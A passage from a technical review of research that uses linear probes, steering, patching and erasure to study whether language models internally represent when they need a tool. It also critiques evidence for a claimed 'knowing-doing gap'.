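Level and environment together might account for much more. Each environment has recognizable wording, and in most of them the level determines something visible, such as the number of digits, the size of a matrix or whether the names are invented. The MD5 hash of "hello" and the sum 20 + 20 are both easy tasks, but a model may well fail the first and solve the second. If a model solved every easy task in 12 environments and none in the other three, its accuracy on easy tasks would be 80%, close to Qwen3-14B's 78%. A classifier that only recognized the environment would then have an AUROC of 1 on easy tasks. Sun and colleagues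 don't report results for a text classifier, but one could probably learn which combinations of environment and level a model fails, since each of the 45 combinations has 20 training tasks.

Sun and colleagues do report three other comparisons. In the first, they trained a probe to separate easy tasks from hard ones, leaving out the medium ones, and compared it with the necessity probe by using each to steer the model toward or away from tool calls. At a threshold of 0.7, Qwen3-4B got 84.8% of tasks right with 0.456 calls per task using the necessity probe, and 82.2% right with 0.469 calls using the difficulty probe. Necessity labels therefore seem to add something, though the difficulty probe was trained on only 600 tasks and the necessity probe on 900. The labels could also be adding information about environments. Every environment has as many easy tasks as hard ones, so a probe can't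 learn from difficulty labels which environments the model fails in. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment doesn't rule out surface cues.

The second comparison replaced the probe with the model's own expressions of confidence. One controller used the model's answer when asked whether it could solve the task without tools, and another used the probability that its first token would open a tool call. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% with the model's answer and 85.6% with the token probability. But only the probe was trained on labeled outcomes, 900 of them from the same environments, so a text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison.

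Transfer is better evidence that the probe doesn't respond only to the size of the problem. Besides testing transfer within When2Tool, Sun and colleagues applied Qwen3-4B's probe, without retraining, to six sets of ordinary factual questions, which contain no trillion-scale products or invented treaties. It scored between 0.67 and 0.80. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA it scored 0.73 and 0.79, well above the question-only classifier in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' comparison. The two studies used different models and samples, so comparing them is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the probe responds to something besides size.

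Work on problem difficulty suggests that probes pick up partly on surface features and partly on other information. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), surface features explained about half of the variance in a difficulty probe's output. A classifier based on word counts ranked problems by the benchmark's official difficulty split almost as well as the probe, but was much worse than the probe at predicting difficulty on 497 other problems. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that linear probes beat word counts and length at predicting both how hard people find a problem and how often the model solves it. Word counts predicted human difficulty much better than they predicted the model's success.

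Sun and Kazakov show how such baselines change the interpretation of a high score. Their probe for links between tool calls had an AUROC of 0.869. A classifier given only the positions of the calls scored 0.792, and one also using tool names and overlapping text scored 0.830. The hidden states therefore added 0.039 over the stronger baseline, with a 95% interval of 0.012 to 0.063. Without comparable baselines for When2Tool, it is hard to tell how much of its 0.89 to 0.96 could be predicted from visible features of the tasks alone.

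### Need and action in the same hidden states

Cheng and colleagues probed for both labels. They gave four models a calculator for the arithmetic problems and a search tool for TruthfulQA, then compared each model's need for the tool with its choice. The correlations in the last column follow from their counts:

| Dataset | Model | Needs the tool | Calls the tool | Mismatch | Correlation of need and call |
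|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 49.1% | 41.7% | 0.22 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-4B | 20.9% | 18.4% | 26.5% | 0.16 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6% | 18.9% | 38.5% | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.2-3B | 52.1% | 28.2% | 54.0% | −0.07 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3-8B | 26.3% | 21.7% | 31.1% | 0.15 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3-4B | 31.3% | 35.7% | 41.8% | 0.06 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 26.9% | 30.8% | 0.23 |
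| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 27.2% | 19.8% | 32.8% | 0.10 |

Seven of the eight combinations had a higher mismatch rate than a model that never called the tool, whose mismatch rate would equal the share of problems on which it needed the tool. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator for 25% of the arithmetic problems on which it needed one and for 31% of those on which it didn't. The direction of the errors also varied. Qwen3-8B called the calculator too often but searched too rarely.

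Cheng and colleagues then trained separate linear probes for need and action at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question. They trained on 70% of the examples and measured MCC on the rest. On arithmetic, the need probes for most models scored above 0.4 across much of the middle and late layers. On TruthfulQA, they did so at far fewer positions, mainly near the last token in the Llama models. The action probes scored above 0.4 over broad regions on both datasets.

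Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast. Over its 80 layers and the last five tokens, these are the shares of positions where the probes reached an MCC of at least 0.4:

| Dataset | Need probe | Action probe |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 86% | 99% |
| TruthfulQA | 40% | 90% |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that need is easier to predict on arithmetic because a problem's form shows how difficult it is. The problems come from 13 families, including one-step sums of numbers below 100, products of two three-digit numbers and chains of up to 39 single digits. A probe could predict need well by recognizing the family, so the same objection applies to the arithmetic scores as to When2Tool's. The TruthfulQA scores are lower but harder to attribute to the visible size of the problem.

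### The knowing-doing gap

Cheng and colleagues argue from these probes that tool use has two stages. The model first forms an internal judgment of whether it needs the tool, which they call cognition, and then acts on that judgment. They treat the need probe's prediction at the last token and last layer as the judgment, and ask which stage the mismatches come from.

One analysis of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B traced each question from the measured need for a tool to the probe's prediction to the model's action. On both datasets, the largest group of errors by far was questions where the probe was right but the model's action was wrong. Many mismatches occurred where the probe's output was close to 0 or 1, so they weren't confined to uncertain cases.

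The directions of the need and action probes seem to explain why the judgment of need has so little effect on action. In some middle layers, especially in the Qwen models on arithmetic, the probes' weight vectors point in partly similar directions. In the late layers at the last token, just before the model generates its next token, they are nearly at right angles. The same pattern appears in Llama-3.1-70B. If the action were read directly from the judgment of need, the vectors should align there. Cheng and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap" and conclude that reliable tool use depends mainly on getting models to act on what they already recognize.

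This diagnosis is appealing in practice because, if a model's hidden states already encode when it needs a tool, a small probe could pass that information to whatever controls the tool call. Otherwise, the model would have to be trained to recognize its limits, which may be hard.

### An accurate probe and the model's belief

The tracing depends on treating the probe's prediction as the model's belief. But Cheng and colleagues trained the probe on measured need, so it estimates whether a tool is needed. When the probe is accurate and the model often acts against need, most mismatches will look like the model failing to act on what it knows.

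Their own numbers show how automatic this is. In a further experiment, they forced the models to follow the need probe on held-out questions, so the mismatch that remained was the probe's own error rate:

| Dataset | Model | Original mismatch | Probe's error rate | Least share of mismatches with the probe right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-8B | 41.6% | 9.4% | 77% |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 14.8% | 61% |
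| TruthfulQA | Qwen3-8B | 30.5% | 19.9% | 35% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.7% | 15.9% | 45% |

The last column follows from the two before it. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, 41.6% of questions are mismatches and the probe is wrong on 9.4% of all questions, so mismatches that the probe gets right must make up at least 32.2% of all questions. Any predictor with the same error rate would give the same minimum, including one that read only the text.

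A rule that uses no information about the problem or the model can still produce a large "knowing-doing gap". Always predicting "not needed" would be right on 85.5% of Qwen3-8B's arithmetic problems. It would also be right on 1,526 of the model's 1,666 mismatches (92%), because nearly all of them are unnecessary calls. Using this rule to trace errors would therefore attribute 92% of the mismatches to the second stage. In the other three cases, the rule would be right on only 22% to 48% of mismatches, so a large gap there requires a more informative predictor.

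On TruthfulQA, the held-out figures show only that the probe was right on at least 35% and 45% of mismatches. The true shares could be much higher, but the tracing seems to include the 70% of questions used to train the probe. With 4,096-dimensional hidden states, a linear probe can fit any labels on about 570 training questions. It would then make artificially few errors on those questions, so first-stage failures would look less common than they are.

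A need probe could predict when a model needs a tool even if the model's hidden states don't encode that need. The probe could read the size of the numbers from the hidden states and learn from the training labels how size relates to failure. Similarly, a teacher who has marked a hundred of a pupil's tests may be able to predict from the number of digits which multiplications the pupil will get wrong. The pupil must notice the digits to attempt the problem, but may not know that long problems are risky.

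In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) described 768 patients to four models and probed for whether each patient had diabetes. The probes' AUROC levelled off at 0.81 to 0.83, about the same as conventional classifiers reach on this dataset. The information in the patient descriptions could account for this performance. The result shows that the relevant measurements are linearly readable from the hidden states, but the probes could have learned how those measurements relate to diabetes from the labels.

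A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that a model represents its own reliability. One test is whether another model's hidden states predict the need equally well. In Ashuach and colleagues' experiments, they did so on mathematics, and Cheng and colleagues' need signal is strongest on arithmetic. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states had a small advantage, so the case for self-knowledge may be better on TruthfulQA, where the probes score lower. A second test is to compare problems the model reliably solves with problems of the same family and size that it doesn't.

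### Asking the model directly

Cheng and colleagues also asked each model whether it needed a tool before letting it answer. On arithmetic, the MCC between these yes-or-no answers and measured need was only 0.07 to 0.23. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every question, and the other three models scored between −0.04 and 0.19.

If we took these answers as the models' beliefs, the diagnosis would often be reversed. Qwen3-8B's actions contradicted its stated answer on only 2% of arithmetic problems, so nearly all of its errors would come from misjudging need. Cheng and colleagues argue against this reading because models tend to stay consistent with an answer already in the context, and because asking the question changed whether they called a tool on up to 49% of examples. They add that models may be poor at putting internal information into words. These objections are fair, but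 they leave the study without a measure of belief independent of the need labels.

Choo and colleagues also found that probes identified what a request required much more accurately than the models themselves did when prompted with four examples. But the probes were trained on 1,600 labeled requests, so part of their advantage may come from what they learned about the researchers' categories from the labels.

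A knowing-doing gap assumes that the model's policy is to call a tool only when it can't get the answer without one. But a model might reasonably use a calculator for a sum it would get right anyway, if nothing in the prompt penalizes the call. The unnecessary call would be wasteful, but it wouldn't conflict with what the model encodes about need. Failures to call a tool that the model needs are better evidence of a problem. They make up only 140 of Qwen3-8B's 1,666 arithmetic mismatches, but most of the arithmetic mismatches for Qwen3-4B and both Llama models.

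### What a low cosine between two probes means

Cheng and colleagues compared the need probe's weights, $w_n$, with the action probe's weights, $w_a$, by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(w_n,w_a)=\frac{w_n\cdot w_a}{\lVert w_n\rVert\,\lVert w_a\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the two probes' weight vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions and 0.011 for the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3.1-70B. The cosines at that model's last layer were −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA, hardly more than random directions would give. A near-zero cosine could therefore mean that the model represents need and action separately, or that the estimated weights are mostly noise.

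Noise is a serious possibility because the training data don't determine the weights, so a probe can predict well even if many of its weights are arbitrary. A probe with 4,096 weights trained on about 570 TruthfulQA questions has some 3,500 dimensions along which the weights can change without affecting its output on any training question. With 2,800 arithmetic problems, about 1,300 such dimensions remain.

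*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) raises this problem for probes with 2,048 dimensions and 64 training examples. As a check, it refits each probe on 200 random resamples of the training pairs and counts the direction as stable if its average cosine similarity with the original is above 0.8. This test is easier to pass than a comparison between independent samples, because each resample shares many examples with the original data.

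A stricter check is to split the questions into two halves, fit a need probe on each, and measure the cosine between the two probes. This gives a ceiling for the cosine between the need and action probes. If two estimates of need have a cosine of only 0.1 with each other, a low cosine between need and action is unsurprising. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) measured the stability of a sentiment direction this way. It averaged over 100 random splits and kept all examples on the same topic in the same half, so that shared topics couldn't inflate the agreement.

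Each half has fewer examples than the full dataset, so its weights are noisier. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this. If *r* is the cosine between the two halves, the expected cosine between two independent probes trained on full-sized datasets is

$$\rho=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

If the errors in the need and action weights are independent, then approximately

$$\cos_{\text{observed}}\approx\cos_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\rho_n\,\rho_a}$$

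Suppose the cosine between the halves is 0.1 for need and 0.3 for action. The corrected values are 0.18 and 0.46, so even identical true directions would have an observed cosine of only about 0.29. An observed cosine of 0.05 would correspond to a true one of about 0.17. If the cosines between the halves were instead 0.8 and 0.9, identical true directions would have an observed cosine of about 0.92, and an observed 0.05 would be good evidence that the weights differ.

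*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used the same reasoning to support a near-zero result. It tested whether irrelevant context affected the same questions in different models and found almost no correlation. On one benchmark, noise would have reduced a true correlation of 0.30 only to about 0.22, so noise alone couldn't explain the result.

Cheng and colleagues don't report this ceiling. Noise affects every layer, so it could more easily explain the low cosines than their fall between the middle and late layers of the Qwen models. But it may affect some layers more than others, so the ceiling would need to be measured at each position.

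### Weights, correlated features and labels

Even precisely estimated weights can mislead, because a probe uses some weights only to cancel out other variables. In the toy example, the directions that store the decision, (1, 0), and document length, (1, 1), have a cosine of 0.71. The probes that read them, (1, −1) and (0, 1), have a cosine of −0.71, so comparing the weights gives the wrong sign.

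*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* found that probe weights pointed in a very different direction from the difference between class means. Across 150 probes, the median cosine between the weights and a vector nearly identical to that difference was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights were also less stable. Among five versions of each probe, the least similar pair had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the difference in means. Any two versions shared three-quarters of their training questions, so probes trained on separate halves of the questions would probably agree less.

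For comparing what two probes read, the correlation between their scores on held-out questions is more informative than the cosine:

$$\mathrm{corr}(s_n,s_a)=\frac{w_n^{\top}\Sigma\,w_a}{\sqrt{(w_n^{\top}\Sigma\,w_n)(w_a^{\top}\Sigma\,w_a)}}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. If one probe uses only the first coordinate and the other uses only the second, the cosine between their weight vectors is zero, but if those coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, the probes' scores do too. Unlike the cosine, the correlation between scores doesn't change when we rescale the coordinates of the hidden states.

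A low correlation between the two probes' scores wouldn't establish a knowing-doing gap either. The need and action labels have correlations between −0.07 and 0.23, so the predictions of two perfect probes would be just as weakly correlated. To that extent, the probes' different directions reflect the mismatch in behavior but don't explain it.

A model might always act on its belief about whether it needs a tool, but often be wrong. Its action probe would detect that belief, while its need probe, trained on actual failures, might detect the size of the numbers instead. The two probes' weights could then be nearly at right angles, and researchers who traced errors through the need probe would attribute most of them to the action stage. But the errors would come from the model's poor knowledge of its own limits, not from a gap between knowing and doing. To distinguish this model from the one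 Cheng and colleagues describe, researchers would have to change what the hidden state encodes about need and see whether the model's tool calls change too.

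## Testing whether the model uses the direction the probe found

Researchers usually test whether a model uses what a probe reads in one of three ways. Steering adds a vector to the hidden state, patching replaces the hidden state with one from another prompt, and erasure removes the information along one or more directions.

### Information that is readable but unused

A later layer's weights determine how it responds to a hidden state. Suppose the next layer in the toy example uses only the second number, which stores document length. The probe (1, −1) still predicts the decision perfectly, but adding any multiple of (1, 0) to the hidden state doesn't change the output.

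A probe can also read information many layers before that information affects the model's choice. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of prompts that differ in one verb. The models typically called a tool when the request began with a verb like "write" and replied in text when it began with one like "discuss". In all seven models, a linear probe at the last prompt token separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.9 within the first two layers. But in Qwen3-8B, the difference that controls the call stayed near zero for the first fifteen layers and grew sharply only in layers 20 to 23. Because the verb and the choice always went together in these prompts, the early probe would look like a good probe of the model's choice, although it probably just reads the verb.

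A probe can fail even when the information is present, because the information may be encoded nonlinearly or at another token. In Qwen3-8B, replacing a hidden state affected the choice mainly at the verb in early layers and at the last token only in later layers, so probing a single position could miss information the model uses.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction *v* and lets the model continue from there:

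$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

For a router that chooses between long-context (LC) answering and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), *v* could be the average hidden state on questions it sends to LC minus the average on questions it sends to RAG. If the model uses this direction, adding *v* to the hidden state should turn RAG choices into LC choices, and subtracting it should do the reverse. The standard control is to add a random vector of the same length at the same place. The result is convincing if choices flip both ways, random vectors cause far fewer flips, and the output is otherwise normal.

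Random vectors are a weak control, because in thousands of dimensions they are almost at right angles to any particular direction the model uses. A stronger control is the difference in hidden states between two groups of questions that get the same choice, such as questions about novels and questions about papers that all go to RAG.

Steering near the output can succeed even if the model doesn't represent a decision, because adding the right vector to the final hidden state makes "LC" more probable. In earlier layers, a large push can create a hidden state that never occurs naturally. If the choice then flips, this shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model's choices normally depend on it. Steering may also fail even if the model uses the direction, because the push is too small or at the wrong layer. In one of Gong and colleagues' tests on Granite-3.3-8B, steering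 stopped 35.5% of tool calls at the standard strength and 88.5% at one and a half times that strength.

### Patching

Patching uses hidden states that the model itself produces. The researcher runs the model on a question it sends to LC, saves the hidden state at one layer and position, and substitutes it into a run on a question the model sends to RAG. If the choice switches to LC, the saved state carries enough information to change the choice. As a control, the researcher can patch other positions. Another control is to use a state saved from a different question that the model sent to RAG, which should leave the choice unchanged.

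However, a whole hidden state contains everything that differs between the two prompts at that point. To test the probe's direction, we can patch only the component along it. If $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h_{\text{RAG}}+\big[(h_{\text{LC}}-h_{\text{RAG}})\cdot\hat v\big]\,\hat v$$

The matching control patches everything except that component. If the model uses the direction to decide, the first patch should switch its choice and the control shouldn't.

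Like steering, patching is a trivial test at the end of the network, because the last token's hidden state there fully determines the next token. Patching several components at once can also make them seem unusually important when they aren't. Gong and colleagues found 18 components of Qwen3-8B that recovered 100% of the tool-call score when patched together, but random sets of the same size recovered 98%.

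### Erasure

The simplest form of erasure subtracts the component of the hidden state along the probe's weights, with $\hat w$ scaled to length 1:

$$h' = h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

To test whether a model uses the direction a probe found, researchers can erase the component of the hidden states along that direction. If a router relies on that component, its choices should depend less on the question, while its other abilities stay intact. As controls, researchers erase the same number of random directions, or a related property such as document length.

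In the toy example, erasing (1, −1) moves A and C to (1.5, 1.5) and B and D to (3.5, 3.5), so no probe can recover the better option. But this also changes the second number, which stored lengths of 1, 3, 2 and 4, so any change in behavior could be due to length. Subtracting the decision along (1, 0) instead gives (1, 1), (3, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 4), which preserves length. However, when two variables are correlated, no edit can remove every trace of one and leave the other intact. Here the LC documents are shorter on average, so a probe can still get three of the four labels right from length alone.

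Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) introduced this kind of test for language models in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to read a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's hidden states, then erased the direction the probe had found. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words, and compared this with the effect of erasing random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much BERT relied on that property.

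*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe is likely to use correlated features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Erasing what the probe uses can therefore leave part of the concept in place and destroy features that the model needs for its task. *LEACE* later made linear erasure complete by giving all classes the same mean with the smallest possible change to the hidden states. Correlated variables remain a problem, because making the means equal also removes any average difference between the classes that comes from a variable such as length.

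Erasing the decision at one layer can also fail to show that the model uses it, because later layers may recompute it from tokens that still contain the evidence.

### The tool-call vector

Gong and colleagues applied steering and patching to a model's decision whether to call a tool. In Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off, a tool call begins with a special token, so the model's first output token shows its choice. The prompts offered a tool for writing files and gave a programming task. The two prompts in one pair were identical except that one asked the model to "save" a function body and the other asked it to "explore" one. They kept only pairs in which the model called the tool for a verb like "save" but not for a verb like "explore", so the selection guarantees the contrast in behavior. They used 300 pairs to find the vector and 200 to test it.

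Patching the last prompt token at layer 24 of 36 produced a tool call on every test prompt with an analysis verb such as "explore". They then averaged the difference between the paired hidden states at that point:

$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\big(h_i^{\text{execution}}-h_i^{\text{analysis}}\big)$$

This "tool-call vector" is the direction a difference-of-means probe would use. Adding it to analysis prompts raised the call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from execution prompts lowered the rate from 100% to 0%. These changes shifted the call token's score by 1.03 and 1.04 times the normal gap between the two kinds of prompt.

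Gong and colleagues conclude that the vector is both sufficient and necessary for the call. But subtracting it is not the same as erasing it, because subtraction moves an execution prompt to where analysis prompts normally lie. A further experiment is a better test of the direction itself. They swapped the outputs of the MLPs in layers 20 to 23 between paired prompts, then restored either the original component along the vector or everything else:

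| Condition | Calls on execution prompts | Calls on analysis prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 3% |
| MLP outputs swapped | 93% | 95% |
| Swapped, component along the vector restored | 100% | 0% |
| Swapped, everything else restored | 58% | 99.5% |

On analysis prompts, restoring this one component stopped all the calls, while restoring everything else stopped none. This is good evidence that the component along the vector controls the choice in these prompts.

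The vector also worked outside the programming tasks. After adjusting its length, they used it to switch calls on and off in every test prompt for web search, database queries and email. They also tested it in τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. For Qwen3-8B, these had 5,000 to 16,000 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. The table gives the results for all seven models, each with its own vector:

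| Model | Layers left after the change | Calls stopped | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6 | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 15 | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 5 | 95.5% | 45.0% |

Random vectors of the same length never induced a call and stopped at most 17.3% of calls. The two Qwen3.5 results provide little evidence about how the decision forms, because only one layer remains after the change, so steering there is close to adjusting the token scores directly. The results for Qwen3-8B and Mistral are more informative. The transfer is also less impressive for Qwen3.5-4B, since its vector came from the same kind of customer-service conversation as the test.

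Inducing a tool call is stronger evidence that the model uses the direction than stopping one. To induce a call, steering has to make the call token the most probable token, whereas many kinds of disturbance can stop a call by making any other token more probable. When requests implied a need for a tool but did not instruct the model to act, subtracting 1.5 times the vector stopped every call in Qwen3.5-9B, but a random vector of that scaled length stopped 73.8% of them.

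All these tests measure only the first token. They don't show that an induced call chooses the right tool or has valid arguments.

### Suppressing a default

Gong and colleagues found that calling the tool is closer to the default, and that analysis verbs like "discuss" suppress it. A prompt doesn't need a verb like "write" to make a call likely. With neutral verbs such as "handle", Qwen3-8B gave the call token an average probability of 0.85, compared with 0.004 for analysis verbs. The default comes mainly from the part of the prompt that shows how to format a tool call. With that part alone, the probability was nearly 1 for both kinds of verb, and without it, it was nearly zero.

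The swap experiment fits this account. Swapping the MLP outputs moved each group about three-quarters of the way toward the other along the vector, yet both groups still called the tool more than 90% of the time. The boundary must therefore be close to the analysis end, so the model calls the tool unless something moves its hidden state most of the way to that end.

To find what pushes the hidden state, they used transcoders, which approximate an MLP's output as a sum of many features. Each feature is active on certain inputs and adds its own vector to the hidden state. In layers 20 to 23, features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference between the two groups of prompts as those more active on execution prompts. One of the suppressing features is associated with words such as "none" and "nothing".

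Turning off the five strongest suppressors, out of 655,360 features, raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3% to 25.5%. With random suppressors from the same layers turned off instead, the rate was 2.5%. The five features therefore suppress calls, but removing them closed only 9% of the distance between the groups, so most of the suppression must come from elsewhere.

The effect of a verb also depends on the available tool. When asked to "review" something, the model made a call 4% of the time if it had the file-writing tool and 100% of the time if it had a tool for submitting reviews. The verb alone therefore does not determine whether the model calls a tool, although it did in the prompts that the vector came from.

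### Steering the call without steering the need

Cheng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B along the weights of their action probe. They used only questions on which the model had called a tool unnecessarily or failed to call one it needed, and steered it toward the opposite action. This reversed at least 94.5% of the actions in seven of eight combinations of model, dataset and steering direction. In the eighth, steering Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA induced 66.2% of the missing searches.

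The researchers call these flips corrective, but they already knew which way to push. The same push would presumably have made many correct choices wrong. They chose the strength of the push after trying several and report no control with a random direction, so the suppressed calls are weak evidence that the direction is special, though the induced calls are more convincing.

They didn't steer along the need probe because, they argue, no output faithfully shows what the model believes about its need, and they accept that the result for need remains correlational. But steering could still be informative if they measured its effect on tool calls. If steering along the need direction changed the tool calls, the model would at least be sensitive to that direction when it acts. If steering had no effect, that would fit the proposed knowing-doing gap, but it could also mean that the model stores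 need along a different direction from the probe's weights. A patching experiment could avoid relying on the weights by swapping hidden states between two problems of the same family and size, one that the model reliably solves and one that it doesn't.

### Twenty random directions

Sahoo and colleagues tested whether the differences between their three reasoning modes affect what Qwen3-14B does. At layer 32, they added the difference between two modes' average hidden states while the model reworked questions it had got wrong. It now answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same length. Five of the 20 evidently did at least as well, which by the permutation-test formula gives

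$$p=\frac{5+1}{20+1}=0.286$$

The experiment is too small to support their conclusion that the geometry has no functional link to reasoning mode. With 20 random directions, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, so *p* falls below 0.05 only if the targeted direction beats all of them. A direction better than 98% of random ones would do that only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). With 99 random directions, *p* stays at or below 0.05 even if four of them match the targeted direction, so the same direction would pass about 95% of the time.

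The test used at most 15 questions, so the lead of 8 percentage points is about one question. Trying more directions wouldn't make up for having so few questions. Ties are also common because so few scores are possible, and each tie counts against the targeted direction.

Accuracy on questions the model got wrong is also a poor measure of reasoning mode. On a four-option question, switching at random from a wrong answer to another option gives the right one a third of the time, which is about what the random directions achieved. The share of answers that changed mode tests the claim more directly, but Sahoo and colleagues say only that it was comparable for targeted and random directions. Their result therefore doesn't support a causal role, though it doesn't rule one out.

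By the same formula, a single random direction cannot give a *p* below 0.5, and Gong and colleagues used one per comparison. Their evidence is stronger than that limit suggests because the effects are much larger and recur across models. If the tool-call vectors were no better than random ones, they would induce more calls than the random vectors in all seven models less than 1% of the time. A single random vector can still be misleading. At layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, one induced calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts, while those at layers 22, 23 and 25 induced almost none.

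### Acting on what the probe reads

Researchers can also use a probe's output to make the decision. If this improves results, the probe's information is useful to an outside controller, but the model itself may not use it.

*Probing-RAG* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a language model's hidden states can help a system decide when to retrieve passages, even though the model itself makes no such decision. Gemma-2B wrote out its reasoning and an answer. Small classifiers then took the hidden states at several layers, averaged over that text, and predicted whether the answer was wrong. Each classifier had a hidden layer, so these weren't linear probes. If they predicted an error, the system retrieved passages and asked again, up to a set limit. Average accuracy over five datasets was 35.8%, compared with 29.2% without retrieval and 27.4% with one retrieval for every question. The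 system retrieved nothing for 57% of questions.

Cheng and colleagues made models follow the need probe by forcing or blocking the token that opens a tool call, so the model's own choice had no effect on the outcome. Qwen3-8B's arithmetic mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, but much of that drop doesn't require a probe, since blocking every call would reduce them to about 14.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, blocking every call would leave about 41%, compared with 14.8% with the probe, so most of the reduction depends on the probe's information.

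Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose how the model's reply begins, a method they called Probe&Prefill. If the probe's estimate of the need for a tool is below a threshold, the reply starts with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts with a statement that the model needs one. The model then continues the reply and can still act against the opening sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, this method cut tool calls by 38% on average over six models and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. On hard tasks, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points.

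The average hides large differences between models. Accuracy fell by 9.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B and rose by 5.2 on Llama-3.3-70B. Results at other thresholds suggest that the probe had little to do with that rise. These are the accuracies and total calls on 2,250 tasks, with a third version that forces the format of a direct answer or a tool call:

| Threshold | Qwen3-4B, opening sentence | Llama-3.3-70B, opening sentence | Llama-3.3-70B, forced format |
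|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.1%, 2,216 calls | 88.4%, 2,976 calls | 79.0%, 3,609 calls |
| 0.5 | 88.5%, 1,309 calls | 88.3%, 2,871 calls | 56.0%, 1,830 calls |
| 0.9 | 74.7%, 657 calls | 89.2%, 2,804 calls | 33.9%, 366 calls |

When the threshold is higher, more tasks get the sentence about answering directly. Qwen3-4B follows that sentence, but the large Llama model behaves almost the same whichever sentence it gets. Llama's gain over the ordinary prompt therefore seems to come from any such opening sentence. A comparison with sentences chosen at random, in the same proportions, would show how much the probe contributes.

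### Thresholds and new data

The right threshold depends on what a call costs and how often it helps. Let *p* be the chance that the model fails without the tool, *r* the chance that it succeeds with it, and *c* the cost of a call as a fraction of the value of a correct answer. Calling is worthwhile if *r* − *c* is greater than 1 − *p*, or

$$p > 1-r+c$$

With *r* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.05, the threshold is 0.10, well below the usual 0.5. But if the tool succeeds only 60% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.45.

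This rule works only if the probe's probabilities are accurate for the new questions, and a change in the mix of questions can make them inaccurate. Suppose half the training questions needed a tool but only a tenth of the new ones do, and nothing else differs. An output of 0.5 would then correspond to a true probability of 0.1. The probe could still rank questions as well as before, with the same AUROC, but the old threshold would trigger far too many tool calls.

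Sun and colleagues also tested tasks that require three steps in a row. The best threshold varies a good deal, from 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.9 for Qwen3-1.7B in their summary results. They chose these thresholds on the test tasks, so the results are somewhat optimistic. On Search-o1, a benchmark for agents that search for information, their method cut search calls by up to 56% without lowering accuracy.

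Baek and colleagues found that the best threshold also varies between datasets. Making retrieval more likely raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 32.3% to 38.9%, but lowered it on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 44.3% to 41.3%. Their classifiers predict whether an answer is wrong, not whether retrieval will improve it. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, retrieving once for every question reduced accuracy by almost 5 points.

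The benefit was also smaller on datasets outside the classifiers' training data. Compared with never retrieving, Probing-RAG gained 7 to 11 percentage points on the three datasets that supplied its training questions. It gained 4.0 points on MuSiQue and 0.4 points (two questions out of 500) on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the two new datasets.
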